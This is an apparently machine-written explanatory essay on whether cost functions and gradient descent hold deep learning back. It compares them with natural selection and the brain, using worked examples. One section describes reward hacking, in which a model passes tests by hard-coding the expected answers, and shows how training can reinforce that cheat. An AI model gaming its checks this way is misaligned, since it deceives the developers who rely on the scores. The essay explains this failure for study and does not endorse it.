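# Are cost functions and gradient descent holding deep learning back? The comparison with evolution and the brain

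## What a cost function is, and what it would mean for it to hold deep learning back

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks with many layers. In nearly all deep learning, the designers write a cost function (also called a loss function or objective function), a rule that turns the network's behaviour into one number, and a program adjusts the network to make that number small. Evolution produced brains without anyone writing a cost function for it, and neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain uses one. Some researchers therefore suspect that the cost function, or the way deep learning uses it, limits what deep learning can do.

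Lex Fridman put that suspicion to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, released on May 8, 2020. Sutskever had just called the cost function the "big idea" behind training networks, and Fridman asked whether anything works without one. Sutskever named generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. He said that one understands such a pair by asking where the game between them settles, and he doubted that it means much to speak of the game's cost function. He felt the same about evolution and the economy. One can talk about regions they move toward, but he didn't think a cost function was the most useful analogy. Sutskever allowed that someone might find a profound new approach that gives cost functions a less central place in deep learning, but he said, "I would not bet against cost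 functions."

Sutskever said that the process that produced human intelligence has no useful cost function, yet he expected artificial intelligence to go on needing one. These views seem to be in tension partly because "cost function" can mean many different things. Looking at exactly what happens when a network learns helps to tell those meanings apart.

### One step of gradient descent

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, an adjustable number. In the layered networks of Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, a unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes the total through a smooth curve to produce its own output. The cost is the squared difference between the network's outputs and the desired ones, summed over all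 the examples. (They halve the sum, which only rescales it.)

The smallest possible case has a single weight and no curve. Suppose the weight is 1, the input is 2 and the target is 6. The output is 1 × 2 = 2, which misses by 4, so the squared error is 16. For any weight w the squared error is (2w − 6)², and its slope is 4(2w − 6), which is −16 at w = 1. The minus sign means that a slightly larger weight gives a smaller error. Gradient descent moves the weight against the slope, by the slope times a small number called the step size. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The output is now 3.6, and the error has dropped to 5.76. A second step brings the weight to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07, and further steps approach a weight of 3, where the error is zero. The step size has to be small because above 0.25, each update in this example would overshoot by more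 than the last.

A real network has millions or billions of weights, and the gradient lists the slope of the cost with respect to each one. Fortune (2026) compares gradient descent to a blindfolded hiker who looks for the bottom of a valley by taking small steps and feeling whether the ground slopes down.

The hard part is computing the slopes. Backpropagation gets them all from one forward pass and one backward pass. Nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network to measure the change in cost would take a billion extra runs per step for a network with a billion weights. Suppose a network has two weights in a row, 1 and then 2, with an input of 2 and a target of 6. The value between the weights is 2 and the output is 4, so the squared error is 4, and it changes at a rate of −4 per unit of output. The second weight multiplied a value of 2, so its slope is −4 × 2 = −8. For the first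 weight, the algorithm multiplies the −4 by the second weight to get −8, the slope for the middle value, and then multiplies that by the input to get −16. The same procedure works through any number of layers.

This is an answer to the credit assignment problem, which is to work out which connections or neurons were responsible for a good or bad result. The problem is hard in networks with many layers because, as *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* explains, the effect of a neuron in an early layer depends on what comes after it. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* divides the problem into "spatial" credit assignment, which carries the signal across layers or brain areas, and "temporal" credit assignment, which carries it back to earlier moments.

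Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its middle, which no single input gives any evidence about. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns, it had found a solution with just two intermediate units, and nobody had specified what those units should represent. Another network learned the relationships in two family trees from 100 of the 104 facts and got the other four right. But Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that the procedure in its current form was not a plausible model of learning in brains, and they took their results as a reason to look for more biologically plausible ways of doing gradient descent.

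### Four assumptions that can come apart

Standard deep learning makes four assumptions. Each has a known exception, which still relies on much of the other three.

| Assumption | Something that drops it | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Someone states the cost function in advance | Natural selection, for which nobody wrote down a score | Some organisms still leave more offspring than others |
| The cost function is one fixed number for the whole system | Adversarial networks, where each of two networks has its own | Each network follows the gradient of its own cost |
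| Learning follows the gradient | Genetic algorithms, which recombine the best-scoring candidates and mutate them at random | A score that the programmer chose |
| Backpropagation computes the gradient | Evolution strategies, which try out random changes to the weights and average them according to their scores | The cost function and, approximately, the gradient |

Despite its name, the method in the last row is close to ordinary gradient descent. García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2025), in *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, classify it as a zeroth-order method, which measures the cost after random changes and never computes its slope analytically. The weighted average of those changes still approximates the gradient. These methods are less efficient because they generally need many more evaluations of the cost, and this problem grows with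 the number of weights. García Fernández and colleagues also point out that backpropagation only computes the gradient, and a separate rule determines how the gradient is used to change the network.

Arguments about the brain often treat the assumptions as one. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) holds that the brain has neither a unified cost function nor a master controller that could broadcast gradients to billions of neurons. These claims need separate evidence. Evidence against backpropagation in the brain is not by itself evidence against cost functions, because a brain could have a single cost function and estimate its gradient by trial and error, with no controller. It could also have dozens of cost functions and something very like backpropagation inside each area.

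### Two tests for a cost function that nobody wrote down

The first assumption is the hardest to check, because a learning rule can follow the gradient of a cost function that nobody has stated. There are two mathematical tests for such a function, one strict and one lenient.

For the strict test, suppose a rule changes two weights, a and b, by amounts that depend smoothly on both. If the two amounts are slopes of one function, the rate at which the change in a varies with b must equal the rate at which the change in b varies with a. Both rates are the same second derivative of that function, taken in a different order. If the rates differ at some point, the rule is not the gradient of any function around that point.

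Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, applied this test to reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, and the result is a little embarrassing for the field. Programmers usually discount later rewards, so that a reward one step away counts for, say, 0.9 of its value. The correct gradient has the discount in two places, and many popular algorithms leave one of them out. Nota and Thomas built a task with two choices: the first decides whether the program reaches a second state, and the second decides whether it collects a reward there. When each choice is a coin flip and the discount is 0.9, the two cross-derivatives come to 0.05625 and 0.0625. They do not match, so the "policy gradient" in this form need not be the gradient of anything. Nota and Thomas then looked at eight algorithms in a widely used software library. All eight implementations leave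 out the explicit weighting, and only one of the eight accompanying papers acknowledged it. (The algorithms differ in other ways too, so the proof does not automatically carry over to each.)

A rule can fail the test and still work. Nota and Thomas discuss temporal-difference learning, a standard method that improves a prediction of future reward by comparing it with a slightly later prediction. Its update is not generally a gradient, but under standard assumptions it still converges to a sensible answer, at least when the predictions are linear in the features. In another of their examples, though, the faulty update drives the program toward the worst possible behaviour. A rule can also pass the test without doing what its designers wanted. *Backward-State Policy Is Part of the Learning Algorithm* (2026) compares several training rules for a system that rounds its numbers. One of them is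 exactly the gradient of the loss without rounding, but it still departs from the reference update.

The lenient test requires only that some fixed function, called a Lyapunov function, always falls as the rule runs. Suppose a rule changes x at the rate −x − y and y at the rate x − y. Its cross-derivatives are −1 and +1, so it fails the strict test. But it passes the lenient one, because the point (x, y) spirals into the origin and x² + y² shrinks at every moment. Without the damping, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x. With very small steps, this is what happens in the simplest example in *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019), a two-player game in which one player adjusts x to lower xy while the other adjusts y to lower −xy. Although each player descends its own cost, together they move the point in a circle. No fixed function can fall throughout,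 because when the point returned to its start, the function would have to be lower than its own value there.

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, think that passing the lenient test tells us a lot about a rule. They prove that if a rule keeps lowering some function, in continuous time or in small enough steps, it can be written as natural gradient descent, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by a matrix that changes how distance between settings of the weights is measured. An update that lowers the function makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the direction of steepest descent, and stretching the space suitably can make the update's direction the steepest. The cost can rise temporarily, as long as it is always lower after a certain interval than before it, because its running average then falls steadily. Shoji and colleagues take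 this as support for the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning.

The lenient test seems to count too much as gradient descent. The theorem assumes that some number improves, but whether such a number exists for brains and ecosystems is in dispute. The matrix is also built from the update, so one has to know the rule before finding the geometry that makes it a gradient, and the result doesn't help predict what an unknown rule will do. Shoji and colleagues say they offer no new learning rule. *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019) distinguishes between explicitly minimising a cost function and having dynamics that can be described as if they minimised a "pseudo" one. Passing the lenient test may show only the second. The strict test comes closer to showing the first, though even a perfect gradient may belong to a function that plays no part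 in the mechanism.

The argument about circles also depends on the cost function staying the same. If the function can change over time, a system can return to its starting point after lowering the current cost at every moment on the way. Defending cost functions this way means giving up the assumption that there is a single fixed one.

### Learning within a lifetime and across generations

A brain learns during one life, in a way that natural selection shaped over many lives. Machine learning researchers make a similar distinction between an inner loop and an outer loop. In deep learning, the inner loop is a training run. The outer loop is the slower process of choosing the network's layout, step size and cost function, which people do by hand or with the help of another search program.

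Of the two loops, learning may have a cost function even if evolution does not. *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012) proposes that an individual brain approximately optimises some internal objective as it learns, and that evolution may have set how much weight each part of this objective carries. It denies that survival and reproduction make a well-defined objective, because what helps an animal survive depends on the other animals around it, which also change.

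Computer scientists have built hybrids with the same structure. García Fernández and colleagues describe memetic algorithms, in which candidates compete and reproduce as in a genetic algorithm, but each also improves during its lifetime, sometimes by gradient descent. Offspring inherit these improvements in the Lamarckian version, while in the Baldwinian version the improvements aren't inherited and only raise a candidate's chance of selection. So the claim that evolution managed without gradients could refer to the loop of selection across generations or the loop of learning within a lifetime.

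### What people want to change

The claim that cost functions hold deep learning back can mean that networks trained with them will never acquire certain abilities, or that they need unreasonable amounts of resources, such as data, to acquire them. The second problem is easier to measure, and investors have begun to fund work on it. The startup Flapping Airplanes, which has raised $180 million according to The Decoder, estimates that humans learn from 100,000 to 1,000,000 times less data than current models. That is the company's own figure, and a gap of any size wouldn't show which of the four assumptions is responsible.

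Proposals fall into roughly four groups. In one group, Sutskever and, in a more theoretical way, Shoji and colleagues would keep the cost function and its gradient but use better networks and data.

Others would make the cost functions richer. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) hypothesise that the brain optimises many cost functions, which differ between brain areas and change as the animal develops. Marblestone returned to the idea on the Dwarkesh Podcast in December 2025, contrasting the simple cost functions that computer scientists use with the complex ones that evolution may have built.

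A third group would replace the gradient with another way of improving a network. Fortune reported in February 2026 that Adaption Labs is investigating what it calls "gradient-free learning". Flapping Airplanes is considering both new loss functions and an alternative to gradient descent.

The most radical proposal is to drop the objective and search without a target score. This differs from the view in *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain*, which rejects a single global objective but allows local learning in separate modules, guided by occasional supervision.

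## Language models: what training on simple cost functions has achieved and where it falls short

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more of it. Developers train it by gradient descent with backpropagation. Language models are a good place to see whether this method holds deep learning back, because companies have pushed it further there than anywhere else. The training has two main stages, each with its own cost function.

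### Predicting the next token

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in the training text, the model gives each possible next token a probability. The cost, called the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text.

Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the", and the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.5, "sofa" 0.3 and "moon" 0.2. If the next word is "sofa", the cost is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. If the model had given "sofa" a probability of 1, the cost would have been 0, and at 0.01 it would have been about 4.61, so the cost is highest for confident mistakes.

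The model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each token. The slope of the cost with respect to a wrong token's score equals that token's probability, and for the right token it equals the probability minus 1. Here the slopes are +0.5 for "mat", −0.7 for "sofa" and +0.2 for "moon". Subtracting these slopes from the scores, a step size of 1, raises the probability of "sofa" to about 0.56 and lowers the cost to 0.57. In a real model, backpropagation uses these slopes to compute the slope of the cost with respect to each weight.

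The average cost can't reach zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If half of all writers put "mat" and half put "sofa", the lowest possible average is about 0.69, which the model reaches by giving each word a probability of one half. So minimising this cost means matching the frequencies in human writing, whether or not that writing is true or useful. Psychologists call the cost of a single word its "surprisal". *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which people took longer to read words with higher surprisal.

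### Learning from graded answers

The second stage is reinforcement learning. Sutskever, who had by then left OpenAI and founded the company Safe Superintelligence, described the usual procedure on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. The model gets a problem and takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps before it produces a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that score is the training signal for every step. Training maximises the expected score, which is the same as minimising its negative.

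If the model makes four attempts and only one is correct, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. A common version of the method subtracts this average from each score, so every token in the correct attempt gets +0.75 and every token in the others gets −0.25. A gradient step then makes the tokens in the correct attempt more likely and those in the others less likely. The grader can be a program that runs tests or checks a proof. It doesn't have to be differentiable, because backpropagation only has to find how the weights affect the probabilities of the tokens.

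This solves the credit assignment problem rather crudely. A blunder in the middle of a successful attempt gets +0.75 like everything else in it, and if all four attempts fail, the model learns nothing from them. Sutskever expects value functions to help by evaluating an attempt before it ends, much as a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong without finishing the game. (He suspects that emotions do part of this job in people.) But he thinks training could reach the same result without a value function, only more slowly.

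Language model training therefore already departs from one of the four assumptions, that a single cost function stays fixed throughout. The cost function changes between the two stages, and many developers add another stage that trains the model on people's ratings of answers.

### What these models can do in late 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems in mathematics. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems in all. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech et al. price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. One of OpenAI's papers, which took more than the standard procedure, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the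 prime numbers are spaced. It proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously been able to rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months before December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

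These models do more than search quickly for counterexamples. Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of the 372 results as counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems in djbinder's ranking, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The mathematician Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), called two of the solutions "deeply creative". The two problems were unrelated, but both solutions used a construction that Sauer had thought of as a personal trick.

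This is strong evidence against the claim that networks trained on simple cost functions will never acquire certain abilities, because original mathematics used to be a natural candidate for such an ability. The companies don't publish full recipes for their unreleased models, so some unknown ingredient could have mattered, but the known recipe for reasoning models is the one described above, in which a model learns to predict text and then trains on graded answers. The results are less informative about the other complaint, that the method needs unreasonable resources. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because a program can often check an answer, which makes a good score easy to write.

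### How much text they need

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while a 13-year-old may have heard only about 100 million words. The ratio is 150,000 to one, or somewhat over 100,000 to one after allowing for words that take more than one token. The paper calls this three to four orders of magnitude, but its own figures give five. The comparison understates the model's efficiency a little, because the model also learned a great deal that no 13-year-old knows.

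The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, makes a fairer comparison by giving models only as many words as a child gets. Its two English tracks allow 100 million and 10 million words. One of its tests, BLiMP, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs that differ in one point of grammar. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that the best model in the larger track came within 2.5 percentage points of the human score. In 2025 the organisers limited models to about ten passes through the text, partly because dozens of repetitions are implausible for a child. On May 6, 2026, the best English score in the larger track was 80.75%, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), but the limit on passes makes this hard to compare with the 2024 result.

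Grammar seems to be easier for language models to learn than everyday physical knowledge or conversational norms. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), on the first contest, raised the concern that grammar tests like BLiMP might not measure human-level competence. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, compare ten leading submissions to the 10-million-word track from September 2026. The submissions score 67 to 73 on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50, but only 36 to 41 on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing gives 37.5. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study of conversational norms, such as saying what is relevant, in which models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

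The baselines for the 2025 contest give a rough idea of how much of this is due to next-token prediction. One was GPT-2 Small, an older design that the organisers trained only to predict the next token. The others were versions of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, which combines next-token prediction with a masked objective, where the model recovers hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Charpentier and colleagues tested each version of GPT-BERT using both styles of prediction.

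| Model, trained on 100 million words | Share of next-token training | Language score, next-token style | Language score, masked style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 55.4 | not applicable |
| GPT-BERT, mostly next-token | 93.75% | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| GPT-BERT, balanced | 50% | 60.1 | 62.7 |
| GPT-BERT, mostly masked | 6.25% | 57.8 | 63.0 |

The version of GPT-BERT that trains almost entirely on next-token prediction scores 4.8 points higher than GPT-2. Changing the mixture of objectives from there gains at most one point in the masked style and loses up to 2.4 in the other. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the architecture and training settings, although even a small amount of the masked objective may have helped. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that new objectives and architectures were the most effective approaches in 2025, but no new entry in this track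 beat the old winner on language tasks.

Better data helps too. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) gained 11 points over its baseline in the multilingual track by using a larger model, a vocabulary of single characters, and text that another language model had summarised and translated. The gain doesn't come from data efficiency alone, because the model that rewrote the text had learned from far more language than a child encounters.

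All these entries use a cost function and a gradient, so the contest can't show whether a learner without them would do better. It does show that other changes can reduce the inefficiency a good deal, and that nobody has yet found a cost function that removes it.

### How well they generalise

Sutskever considers data efficiency part of a wider problem. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast. His example was a coding assistant that fixes one bug but introduces a second, then brings back the first when it fixes the second. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He would expect a student who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well to have a better career.

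One explanation is that people have a head start from evolution. Sutskever finds this plausible for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. The explanation works less well for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. Since people also learn those quickly and reliably, he concludes that people may have a better learning method. He has ideas about what that method is but said he couldn't discuss them. He also suggested that individual neurons may compute more than researchers think.

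Since then, the mathematical results have made the strongest reading of his claim hard to defend. A system that could only repeat memorised techniques on familiar problems would not resolve hundreds of open problems across most areas of mathematics. But his claim compared models with people who have had the same amount of practice, and a student with 10,000 hours of practice can also prove new theorems. Counting solved problems therefore can't test the claim. A test would have to teach a person and a model a new skill from the same few examples and then compare them on unfamiliar cases.

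Sutskever puts little of the blame on the cost function. He suspects that companies design their reinforcement learning tasks to resemble the tests they want to score well on, and that the model then does worse at everything else because it generalises weakly. The choice of tasks is a problem with the training data, not the cost function. The cause of the weak generalisation is unknown, and could be the architecture, the learning rule or the cost function.

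### Learning after release

A person in a new job keeps learning, whereas developers normally stop updating a language model's weights when they release it. The model can still adapt to examples and instructions in the text it is given, but this doesn't change its weights, so what it learned is lost unless someone supplies the text again. This adaptation is a kind of inner loop that emerges from next-token training without a separate cost function. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the necessary circuits form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, far more than a child hears, and they found that the BabyLM models could not adapt this way robustly.

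Developers could continue gradient descent after release, but this runs into catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages older abilities. Gradient descent lowers the cost on the examples used in training, so if the old examples are absent, the cost function doesn't penalize the model for losing what it learned from them.

This suggests adding the missing term. Yang and colleagues did something similar when they continued training a small model on harder exercises while also training it to preserve its earlier predictions on ordinary inputs. They ran this twice from the same starting model, and both runs got a higher overall score in the contest than ordinary continued training. The overall score rose only slightly between the two generations of their model, from 42.02 to 42.25, and a model of this size is still far from one that learns on the job for years.

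Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks that forgetting is "totally curable". In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his former student Javed present Oak Lab, a company they founded to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations will always need updating. Their proposed cure builds on continual backprop, which keeps ordinary gradient descent but regularly resets a few little-used units at random so that the network stays able to learn. If Sutton is right, a model can keep learning without giving up backpropagation. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, but has not yet done so.

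### Sutton's objection: prediction is not a goal

Sutton raised a deeper objection to language models in a September 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that predicting the next token is not a real goal because it does not change anything in the world. The model's prediction has no effect on the text that comes next. An agent with a goal acts, sees what happens and learns whether the action helped, while a model that imitates text learns only what a person would have written. In Sutton's view, the model therefore has no standard for judging what would have been the right thing to say.

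Patel later replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the two kinds of learning are continuous. "Imitation learning is just short horizon RL," he said, with episodes that last one token. The mathematics partly supports him. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for producing the token that the human writer used, and 0 otherwise. If it produces that token with probability p, its expected reward is p. Raising p and lowering the cross-entropy, −ln p, move the weights in the same direction. But the slope of −ln p is steeper by a factor of 1/p, so cross-entropy puts much more weight on tokens to which the model gave a low probability. When p is 0.01, the slope is 100 times steeper.

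This doesn't quite answer Sutton, since a reward for matching existing text still doesn't depend on what happens in the world. Patel's other reply is more persuasive. He argues that imitation gives a model the starting point from which it can learn by trial and error, and compares human text to fossil fuels, which are finite but were indispensable for getting from water wheels to solar panels. The mathematical results of 2026 are consistent with this argument, though solving a set problem is a narrower goal than the ones Sutton has in mind. Patel also concedes a good deal to Sutton, since he expects language models to reach human-level intelligence first and then build successors based on Sutton's ideas.

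Sutton objects to this particular cost function and to learning from a fixed store of text. His objection is sometimes taken as an argument against cost functions in general, but reinforcement learning also tries to maximize a number, the reward.

### When the score and the intention differ

To train a model towards a goal, someone has to write the goal as a score, and the score may not capture what they meant. Reward hacking is raising the score in a way the designers did not want. Suppose a model has to write a program, and the score is 1 if the program passes three tests and 0 otherwise. Honest attempts pass 20% of the time. The model can also cheat by writing a program that recognises the three test inputs and returns the expected answers, which always passes but is useless for anything else. If 10% of attempts are cheats, the average score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Subtracting this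 average from each score leaves +0.72 for a cheating attempt and −0.08 on average for an honest one. Training therefore makes cheating more common, which raises the average score.

Gradient descent has worked as intended here, and a more powerful optimiser would find the cheat sooner. A genetic algorithm with the same three tests would favour the same useless program. The fault lies in the score, and in this case more tests, with inputs the model can't predict, would help.

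Next-token prediction has a milder version of the problem. Yang and colleagues give the example of a passage where someone moves a key from a drawer to a box. A model can often predict the next word from the familiar association between keys and drawers, so its cost falls even if it never learns to track where the key is. To address this, they hid more of the nearby clues and chose which predictions count, again changing the cost function and the data.

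A score also leaves out whatever its designers did not measure. Charpentier and colleagues report that in the 10-million-word track of the 2025 BabyLM contest, two versions of a method that hides the words the model finds hardest scored 58.3 and 58.0 on language tasks. On tests of how closely they resembled human readers and learners, they scored 8.4 and 26.7. Someone choosing by the language score alone would pick the first version and miss this difference. Patel made a similar point about AI companies when he joked to Sutskever that the real reward hackers are researchers who care too much about their test scores.

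Some goals are hard to write down as a cost function, and of all the alleged limits, this comes closest to a fault in having a stated cost function at all. A proof checker can test nearly everything that matters about a theorem, but nobody knows how to write such a test for good judgement or a well-run company. One response is to have another model do the grading. The winner of the 2025 BabyLM contest's interaction track learned from a larger model that scored its stories for coherence, readability and creativity. The designers didn't have to define creativity, but this kind of training rewards the smaller model for writing whatever the larger one happens to score highly.

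## Natural selection: whether evolution climbs any function

Natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Nobody has to write down a score for this to happen, but biologists have argued for about a century over whether selection always raises some quantity. The usual candidate is the population's mean fitness, where fitness means expected reproductive success. If selection always raised it, evolution would have a cost function, namely mean fitness with the sign reversed.

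### Wright's landscape and Fisher's theorem

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the best-known picture of this idea in 1932. *Natural Selection and Random Genetic Drift in Phenotypic Evolution* (Lande, 1976) describes it as a landscape. Each position is a mixture of gene variants, or alleles, and the height is the mean fitness of a population with that mixture. If every genotype has a constant fitness and individuals mate at random, selection on a single gene moves the population uphill until it reaches a peak. In one generation, the frequency p of an allele changes by p(1 − p)/(2W̄) times the slope of mean fitness with respect to p, where W̄ is the mean fitness.

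The sickle-cell allele is a standard example. One copy protects against malaria, while two copies cause severe anaemia. Suppose fitness is 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0.2 with two. When the allele's frequency is 5%, the slope of mean fitness is 0.11, and Wright's formula gives a frequency of about 5.3% in the next generation. At 11.1% the slope is zero, mean fitness is at its highest (0.911), and the allele stops spreading. This is gradient ascent with a step size that depends on variation, because p(1 − p) is zero when either allele is missing.

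Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection", from 1930, looks more general. It equates the rate of increase in fitness with the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part that comes from adding up the average effects of single alleles. Because a variance is never negative, many readers concluded that mean fitness can never fall. The philosopher Jonathan Birch points out in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that Fisher can hardly have meant this, since he had constructed a population whose mean fitness declines.

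George Price worked out in 1972 what Fisher's theorem covers, and *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) derives the result in a few lines. Mean fitness can be written as the sum of the alleles' average effects, b, each multiplied by the allele's frequency, p. Over a generation it changes by b·Δp + p′·Δb, where p′ is the new frequencies. The theorem concerns only the first term, which is the change in mean fitness due to changing frequencies, with the effects held at their old values. The second term contains every change in the effects, whether it comes from the weather, the other genes an allele now occurs with, or the behaviour of other individuals. This term can be negative and larger in magnitude than the first.

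Frank compares the first term to gradient descent, which also calculates the effect of each weight while holding the others fixed. In ordinary training, small enough steps are guaranteed to lower the cost because changing the weights doesn't change the cost function. But Fisher's theorem gives no such guarantee, because a change in gene frequencies, however small, can change the genes' effects.

### Lande's equation

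Russell Lande extended the landscape from genes to measurable traits such as body size. His equation is Δz̄ = G∇ ln W̄ (Lande 2011, *Theoretical Population Biology*). Here Δz̄ is the change in the population's average traits over one generation, and ∇ ln W̄ is the gradient of log mean fitness with respect to those averages. G is the genetic covariance matrix, which contains the heritable variance of each trait and how strongly each pair of traits varies together through inheritance.

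Suppose two traits each have a heritable variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. Selection favours more of the first trait, with a slope of 0.1, and less of the second, with a slope of −0.05. The first trait changes by 1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × (−0.05) = 0.06. The second changes by 0.8 × 0.1 + 1 × (−0.05) = 0.03. It increases even though selection favours a decrease, because the genes that raise the first trait tend to raise the second too. Log mean fitness still rises by about 0.1 × 0.06 − 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0045. Lande shows that in a constant environment with constant variation, mean fitness always increases, although the population doesn't follow the steepest route.

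So this is natural gradient ascent, as described in the first section, with G as the matrix. It passes the lenient test for a hidden cost function, since log mean fitness keeps rising, but usually fails the strict one because of G. The main objection to Shoji and colleagues' theorem is that they have to know the update before they can construct the matrix. That objection doesn't apply here, because biologists can estimate G beforehand, from how closely relatives resemble each other, and use it to predict the effect of selection.

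Lande shows that the gradient, which no organism computes, equals the coefficients from regressing individuals' relative fitness on their traits, so the population's existing variation serves as the samples. This resembles a zeroth-order method, in the first section's terms. The process is also noisy. In a small population, luck in who reproduces can push the average traits downhill for a while and occasionally carry them across a valley to another peak. The expected wait for such a crossing grows exponentially with the valley's depth and the population's effective size.

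*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) puts Lande's equation, Newton's method and several deep learning optimisers under a single formula, in which a matrix multiplies a gradient and further terms add momentum and noise. Lande's equation does resemble Newton's method, since both multiply a gradient by a matrix (in Newton's method, the inverse of the curvature). But Frank derives the formula from an identity that holds for any changing population, and says that it is not an empirical hypothesis. Even a population that cycled forever would satisfy it, so the formula can't be used to determine whether selection climbs any function.

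### A population that selection makes worse off

Wright's and Lande's results assume that an individual's fitness doesn't depend on how common the different types are. Often it does, and biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two individuals meet, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

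Suppose individuals meet at random, inherit their strategy from a single parent and leave offspring in proportion to their average payoff. In a population with 90% cooperators, a cooperator averages 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and a defector 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The mean payoff is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89. Defectors leave more offspring, so cooperators make up about 84% of the next generation, and the mean payoff drops to about 2.82. This continues until hardly any cooperators remain and the mean payoff approaches 1.

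Fisher's theorem holds at every step of this decline. If each strategy had kept its old payoff, the second generation would have averaged 3.00, a gain of 0.112, which is the variance in payoff (0.325) divided by the mean (2.89). But everyone now meets more defectors, which lowers the average by 0.187, for a net change of −0.075. The mean payoff is 1 + 3x − x², where x is the share of cooperators, and it rises with x from 0 to 1. Selection reduces x, so it moves down the slope of mean payoff from start to finish.

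Similar things seem to happen in nature. Lande considers a trait, such as large size, that helps individuals win contests within a species. As the average size grows, every individual meets bigger rivals, and average body size ends up larger than would be best for the population. He expects such maladaptive evolution to be fairly frequent and thinks it may contribute to some extinctions.

Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, doesn't regard such cases as a problem for Fisher. In his own example, which works like the prisoner's dilemma, selfish individuals do better than their peers, and the idea that individuals strive to maximise their fitness correctly predicts that selfishness will spread. In his view, the falling average refutes a different idea, that adaptation works for the good of the species. Birch objects to crediting selection with the gain but not the loss. The loss comes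 from the increase in defectors, which selection caused. On the question of a cost function, Birch's argument is stronger, because an optimiser has to improve the total, whatever one part of it does.

The dilemma rules out mean fitness as the function that selection climbs, but it doesn't rule out every other function. For example, the share of defectors rises throughout, so even this population passes the lenient test.

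### A population that goes in circles

Rock-paper-scissors rules out that possibility. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Every win is somebody else's loss, so the mean score is always zero. If half the population plays rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors, rock averages 0, because it beats scissors as often as it loses to paper. Paper averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and scissors −0.25. Paper spreads, which gives scissors an advantage, and once scissors are common, rock does best again.

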